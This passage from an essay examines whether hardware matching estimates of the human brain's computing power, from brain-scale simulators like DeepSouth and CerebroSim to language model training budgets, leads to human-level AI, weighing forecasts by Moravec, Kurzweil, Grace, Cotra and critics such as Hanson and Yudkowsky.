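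Simulating signals one by one takes far more energy. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) describes a simulator that runs a standard model of a small patch of cortex slightly faster than real time. It runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rewire for each task, and uses 25 billionths of a joule per event, which the paper claims is the lowest for any simulation of this model. At 10^14 signals per second, this comes to 2.5 megawatts, 125,000 times what the brain uses.

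The forecasts for 2023 and 2025 were about the price of hardware, so the hardware's energy use doesn't make them wrong. Energy use does affect the cost of running hardware that matches a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, LineShine's electricity alone costs $4,200 an hour.

### DeepSouth

In December 2023, the year given in Kurzweil's forecast, Western Sydney University announced a computer on the scale of a human brain in *World first supercomputer capable of brain-scale simulation being built*. The university said the machine, called DeepSouth, would perform 228 trillion synaptic operations per second, about as many as a brain is thought to perform. It planned to build DeepSouth from commercially available FPGAs and have it running by April 2024.

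The figure of 228 trillion is reasonable as a count of signals. It is enough for 10^14 synapses to each receive 2.3 signals a second, more than the average rate Carlsmith settled on. With 10^15 synapses, it allows each about one signal every four seconds, which is still within his range.

But the same announcement also put the brain at an exaflop, or 10^18 operations per second, which is about 4,400 times the number of synaptic operations. The two figures agree only if each synaptic operation is equivalent to about 4,400 ordinary ones. DeepSouth would match a brain if measured by synaptic operations, but would fall far short if measured against the exaflop figure.

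It isn't clear whether the university finished DeepSouth or what speed it reached. Data Center Dynamics' *Western Sydney University to get DeepSouth neuromorphic supercomputer in 2024* noted that the university had shared little about the hardware. The project's director, André van Schaik, had experience with this approach. *An FPGA-Based Massively Parallel Neuromorphic Cortex Simulator* (Wang, Thakur and van Schaik, 2018) described a design that groups simulated neurons into clusters modelled on the columns of the cortex.

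The 228 trillion figure is therefore best treated as a design target. It also describes how large a network the machine could run, and users would have to supply that network. The university presented DeepSouth as a tool for studying how brains compute. Van Schaik said this was hard to do on ordinary computers because they are too slow and use too much power.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

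Two groups have run networks with 86 billion simulated neurons, and a third has projected that its software could run a network about the size of a human cortex.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Run |
| NEST GPU, 2025 | JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Projected from smaller runs |
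| CerebroSim, 2026 | 18,432 nodes of LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Run |

The figures for Digital Brain come from Feng and colleagues, who built CerebroSim. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, point out that Digital Brain doesn't store information about individual synapses. Their own NEST GPU software does, so it needs much more memory. They ran it on up to 1,024 GPUs, which held about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. The supercomputer centre's rules prevented larger runs, so they made estimates for those by having a few GPUs build their share of a bigger network without running it.

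CerebroSim is the largest of the three, but it uses point neurons, which have no branches or internal chemistry. Its synapses have fixed strengths, so the network can't learn. Feng and colleagues left learning out because they thought there wasn't enough evidence to set its rules for a whole brain.

The model's large-scale layout is based on brain scans. It divides the brain into about 20,000 small blocks, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. Scans that trace bundles of nerve fibres determined how likely each block was to connect to each other block. Within those limits, the program drew the individual connections and their strengths at random. The model therefore has roughly the right number of neurons in roughly the right places, but its synapses don't reproduce those of any particular person.

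Much of the achievement is in how the program handles communication. A spike takes time to travel down a nerve fibre, and in the model this delay averages 76 simulation steps. The program uses that time to bundle small messages and send them before they are due, while the processors keep calculating. Feng and colleagues found that this made the whole simulation run 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it did with the standard method.

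CerebroSim ran at 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 1 percent of the peak rate of the nodes it used. This is close to Kurzweil's brain estimate but doesn't support it, because comparing the two requires knowing how long the machine took to simulate each second of brain activity. Feng and colleagues report that the main calculation took about 2,900 seconds, but not how much brain activity it covered. It is therefore unclear whether any machine has run a network of this size in real time, let alone one with realistic neurons.

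Smaller simulations suggest that running in real time is difficult. Golosio and colleagues also simulated part of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 V100 chips. The simulation ran about 15 times slower than real time. The network had about 1/4,000 as many synapses as a human brain, but the chips' combined peak of 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 32 bits is half of Carlsmith's estimate for a human brain. Golosio and colleagues identify sending spikes between machines as the main bottleneck for networks of simple neurons.

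Like the slow mouse simulations, this is only weak evidence against Carlsmith's estimate, which is for a functional match. But it means that a computer can exceed a brain estimate in the grid by a wide margin and still be far too slow to simulate even a heavily simplified brain.

CerebroSim's designers used it to imitate a resting brain in normal and epileptic conditions, and plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons from the area that handles touch. Firing was more irregular and clustered in the epileptic version. The difference is plausible, but the plot covers fewer than one in ten million of the simulated neurons. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match the signals seen in brain scans, and that no recording method captures individual spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity at the same time.

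## Whether matching hardware brings matching ability

A computer that reaches a brain estimate is fast, and nothing so far makes it intelligent. Forecasters who go on to predict human-level AI rely on a further argument, which usually runs like this:

1. What AI programs can do depends mainly on how much computing they have.
2. A brain's worth of computing is enough to do what a brain does.
3. So human-level machines will arrive at the brain-equivalence date or soon after it.

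The conclusion also depends on someone finding the right software by then. Moravec thought fast hardware would more or less lead to the software. Kurzweil expected the software to come from studying the brain.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI made slow progress between 1960 and 1990, which Moravec attributed to a lack of computing power. General computing power grew 100,000-fold over those years, while shrinking budgets kept AI programs at about 1 MIPS. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled every year and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. By then programs could read printed text and transcribe speech, and robot vehicles had driven across the country. In 1996, a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, so at 1 MIPS the proof would have taken nearly five years.

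Moravec compared chess with the rest of AI. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines from 1960 onward, and chess programs improved steadily while most of AI stood still. He credited both better ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the programs could examine.

This is decent evidence that slow computers held back some of AI, but weaker evidence about AI in general. Looking further ahead reliably improves a chess program, and nobody knew of anything similar for common sense. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, blamed a lack of ideas instead, and Moravec recalled him joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins.

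### Hanson's objections

In the commentary on Moravec's paper, the economist Robin Hanson questioned the choice of examples. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because those fields seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems that they thought depended on how much knowledge a program contained, and they blamed their slow progress on the amount of knowledge people had to enter. If they were right, faster computers would have helped them little.

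Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, but he considered computing "the pacing factor for AI" at the time.

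Hanson also asked whose computers mattered. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by firing most of the researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec worked through an example in which 1,000 researchers each have a 100-MIPS workstation costing $100,000 a year, the price of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The workstations become fast enough in year 20. If ten researchers share the whole computer budget instead, their machines become fast enough in year 14.

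But Moravec didn't believe ten people could do the job by then, because discoveries depend on luck and therefore on many attempts. In his example, the hardware sets the earliest possible date, but the number of experiments people can carry out may set a later one. Hanson pointed out that a complete model would have to include how many attempts AI needs and how that number depends on both researchers and machines.

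Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence, added that speed was "just one necessary condition". He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had stressed how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, and that little had come of it. Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while by his estimate the computers of AI's early decades had been a hundred million times too slow. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that 1 MIPS was enough for human intelligence, but it doesn't show that 100 million MIPS would be.

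Hanson later came closer to Moravec's view of computing. Bayesian Investor (2017), a blog, cites Hanson's argument that algorithms and hardware have improved at similar rates in several fields because better hardware causes better algorithms. According to the blog, this happens because cheap computing lets researchers test more ideas. If so, better hardware can lead to greater ability even when much of the improvement comes from new algorithms.

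### Kurzweil's reason for 2029

Kurzweil predicted affordable hardware by around 2023 and a machine that passes the Turing test by 2029. He expected scientists to develop the software mainly by scanning brains and copying their design. According to AI Impacts, he argued in 2005 that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data.

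AI Impacts noted that he never compared this pace with the pace of hardware or converted it into years, so the argument doesn't explain why the software should be ready by 2029. The brain data has also come more slowly than he expected, as the state of mouse-brain mapping shows.

In his 2001 essay, however, Kurzweil also predicted that computers would be able to read and understand text by the 2010s, and that people could then have them read all the world's literature. This other route is much closer to how companies have built language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. If a machine passes his test by 2029, he will have been right about the date, though probably not for the reason he found most compelling.

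### When Moravec's hardware was already affordable

Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, tested the argument using Moravec's estimate, which existing hardware had already reached. She converted his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, using a relationship between the two measures that Sandberg and Bostrom had found in real computers. Hardware of that speed cost about $3 an hour, and she estimated that it had been cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker since about 2009.

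Grace argued that if Moravec's estimate and her prices were right, and if hardware mattered much more than software, "we would already be in the robot revolution". There was no such revolution, so at least one of the assumptions was wrong. She added that anyone sure that human-level hardware had arrived without incident could rule out the idea that hardware is overwhelmingly important.

Her evidence doesn't show which assumption failed. The hardware still cost $1,000 an hour with Kurzweil's estimate of 10^16, and about $100,000 an hour with the roadmap's estimate for a network of spiking neurons. Someone who believed that ability follows hardware could keep that belief by choosing a higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

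AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gave a 30 percent chance that hardware as fast as a brain already cost no more than a human worker, a 45 percent chance that it would reach that price between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would take longer. The simplest version of the calculation put the date it would reach that price between 14 years in the past and 41 years in the future. Since the hardware had probably not arrived, the absence of human-level AI was only modest evidence against the importance of hardware.

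### Training a system and running it

Grace's $3 an hour was the price of running a mind that someone had already built. A newborn's brain has the hardware but needs decades of learning before it can do an adult's work. Moravec recognized the difference between running a mind and training one in 1998. He expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, then copy the results into every machine. But his forecast dates were for the computers inside the robots.

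The simplest estimate of the computing needed for learning multiplies a brain's speed by the length of an upbringing. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10^8 seconds, so with Carlsmith's estimate:

10^15 FLOP/s × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, its 2023 language model, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. FLOP here means the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed. A brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 600 years to do as much computing as GPT-4's training, and nearly 16,000 years for Grok 4's. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the brain's speed.

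| Brain estimate, per second | Thirty years of computing | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec) | 10^23 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10^15 (Carlsmith) | 10^24 | 20 | 500 |
| 2 × 10^16 (Kurzweil) | 2 × 10^25 | 1 | 25 |
| 10^18 (every synapse updated each millisecond) | 10^27 | 1/50 | 1/2 |
| 10^21 (neurons with detailed branches) | 10^30 | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

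By the three lower estimates, companies have already used at least a lifetime's worth of computing on a single model. Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 could do everything an adult can, so a lifetime of computing isn't enough with the methods their developers used.

Hardware that matches a brain may be enough to match its abilities, given better methods. A person who listened to speech for 16 hours a day for thirty years, at an ordinary 200 words a minute, would hear about 2 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on roughly 70 times that much text. The lifetime word count leaves out the head start people get from a brain shaped by evolution and what they learn by acting on the world.

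Comparing energy use gives a similar result. In *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) compared the energy a human body uses in 25 years with the electricity needed to train language models from scratch. The body's energy use was equivalent to that of training a model with about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), which is small by current standards.

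### Cotra's forecast

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote a report that used brain estimates to forecast how much computing it would take to train an AI system, rather than to run one. The report became known as Bio Anchors because it anchored the forecast to several quantities from biology. These included the computing done by a human brain in a lifetime and the computing done by all animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, which comes to more than 10^40 FLOP.

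Her central approach began with a model that does about as much computing per second as a brain. She then estimated how many examples such a model would have to learn from and how long each would last:

training FLOP = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The length of an example matters because feedback takes longer for some skills than for others. A model's prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, but a model that plans a research project may have to work for weeks before its plan can be checked. Cotra made separate calculations for short, medium and long examples and combined them with the other anchors in a weighted average.

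To estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, Ajeya Cotra projected how much companies would spend on computing, how fast it would get cheaper, and how fast better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated a 10 percent chance by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Cotra's forecast now looks too slow, mostly because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a comparison by John Crox. Cotra's figures had effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) growing about 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year, but their efficiency tripled annually. She had based that estimate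 mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

If effective computing grows 3.6-fold a year, it increases about 600-fold in five years; at 10.7-fold a year, it increases about 140,000-fold. When Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, the predicted date for human-level AI was 2030.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that nobody should forecast AI from how much computing the brain does. He compared it to forecasting AI from the brain's energy use. Nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once a computer can draw 20 watts, as the brain does, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thought they would use computing just as differently. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a brain must do most of its work in parallel,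 while a chip can carry out a billion steps one after another each second.

He also argued that how much computing AI requires depends on how much people know about building it. As knowledge grows, the requirement falls, and at some point the rising supply of hardware meets it. Nobody can plot the requirement's falling curve, so nobody can predict when that will happen. A brain provides at most one point on the curve, for a design that evolution found without any understanding. He added that if matching a brain's computing power were enough to bring its abilities within reach, the supercomputers of 1988 should have had the vision and agility of a spider.

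*Brain Efficiency* takes the opposite view, arguing that brains are already highly efficient, so human-level AI will use computing and data in predictable, brain-like ways. On this view, neural networks succeeded where other approaches failed because their designers borrowed from the brain. The argument has some force, but models still need far more text to learn from than people do.

Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten by pointing out that, since 2020, more computing has kept producing better models and no new kind of AI has replaced the kind Cotra assumed. Correcting the growth rates was enough to bring her forecast close to current expectations.

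This is good evidence that computing power predicts progress in AI, which Yudkowsky's argument gave little reason to expect. It is much weaker evidence for using the brain as the threshold. The forecast of 2030 agrees with what many people now believe, but 2030 hasn't come yet, and agreement with other forecasts doesn't confirm it. Alexander wasn't sure whether Cotra's average of the anchors had worked as intended or by luck.

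The choice of anchor also has a limited effect on the predicted date. By Alexander's account, the gap in the model was about twelve powers of ten. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year would close it by about 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold a year by about 2032. At the faster rate, an anchor that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 shifts the date by only three years. A model like this can therefore give a reasonable date even if the brain is a poor guide to what AI needs.

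### The computing that a language model uses

Once trained, a language model needs surprisingly little computing. It produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, and in many large models they are only some of the total. This estimate leaves out the work of referring back to earlier text, which can become substantial in long documents.

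Olin-Ammentorp puts typical speech at 200 words a minute and the average word at two tokens, so a model that keeps up with a speaker produces just under seven tokens a second. The table compares the computing needed for this pace and a faster one with 10^15 FLOP/s. The leading companies don't publish their models' sizes, so the two sizes in the table are only illustrations.

| Active parameters | At speaking pace | At 100 tokens per second |
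|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.3 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 1/750 | 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1/50 |
| 1 trillion | 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1/75 | 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 1/5 |

A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to produce 5,000 tokens a second to use 10^15 FLOP/s. Much less computing than Carlsmith's figure therefore seems to be enough to hold a conversation or write a short program. This doesn't contradict his estimate, which was never a minimum. It also doesn't show that so little computing could do all of a brain's work, since a person who is talking is also seeing, balancing and remembering the conversation.

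Language models also compare well on energy. At 20 watts and 200 words a minute, a person's brain uses 6 joules per word. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models running on Nvidia's data-centre chips typically use less. But the chips achieve this by processing many users' requests at once, which spreads the energy used to fetch the model from memory across those requests, whereas a brain is efficient while handling one stream of experience.

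### What the systems of 2026 can do

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take skilled people and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In its January 2026 table, that length was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put it at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its tasks are too short to measure anything longer reliably. The tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, and an employer would expect a person to succeed well over half the time.

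In a review revised in February 2026, Olin-Ammentorp writes that language models match or exceed people at some language tasks but have limited ability to keep learning over the long term. Olin-Ammentorp adds that good benchmark scores don't always lead to good results in practice, and that AI still has difficulty with the physical world. Models learn most of what they know before anyone uses them, while a person can learn something and use it at once. Carlsmith's definition of "enough" included learning new skills over long periods, so current models don't meet it, even if they write code well.

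These results are stronger support for the claim that ability follows computing than the evidence Moravec had in 1998. They also support part of Hanson's objection. Knowledge was a bottleneck, and researchers got past it by training models on vast amounts of text, which required far more computing than anyone in AI had in 1998. Abilities also arrived in a different order than Moravec expected. He imagined human skills as a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods, with social interaction, movement and hand-eye coordination among the last peaks to go under. But machines became good at conversation while they still struggled with physical work, probably because they had so much written language to learn from.

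But the growth in computing that mattered came mostly from better algorithms, larger budgets and longer training, rather than from the cheaper hardware in the forecasts. Effective computing grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar for recent AI chips grew only about 1.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for roughly a sixth of the growth, and the other three factors account for the rest.

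Moravec had expected budgets to stay small. When David Villa asked in the 1998 commentary why nobody should spend $20 million on a machine with human-level intelligence, Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars, and that too few people thought it would pay off. He expected commercial investment to eventually far exceed any government programme, but thought household and industrial robots would attract it.

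The claim that matching a brain's computing power is enough to match its abilities has not been fully tested. Single chips have passed 10^15 operations per second, and models that use a small fraction of that speed do many tasks that once required a person. This makes the claim more plausible than it was in 2015. If it is true, current machines lack the right training or design, and the estimate of 10^15 doesn't help predict how long that will take to find.

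The claim about timing is weakest for low estimates of the brain's computing power. A supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of 10^14 in 2005, and by Grace's prices anyone could rent that much computing for a few dollars an hour in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The fastest supercomputers passed 10^18 only in 2022, so if that higher estimate is right, human-level AI could still arrive "soon after".
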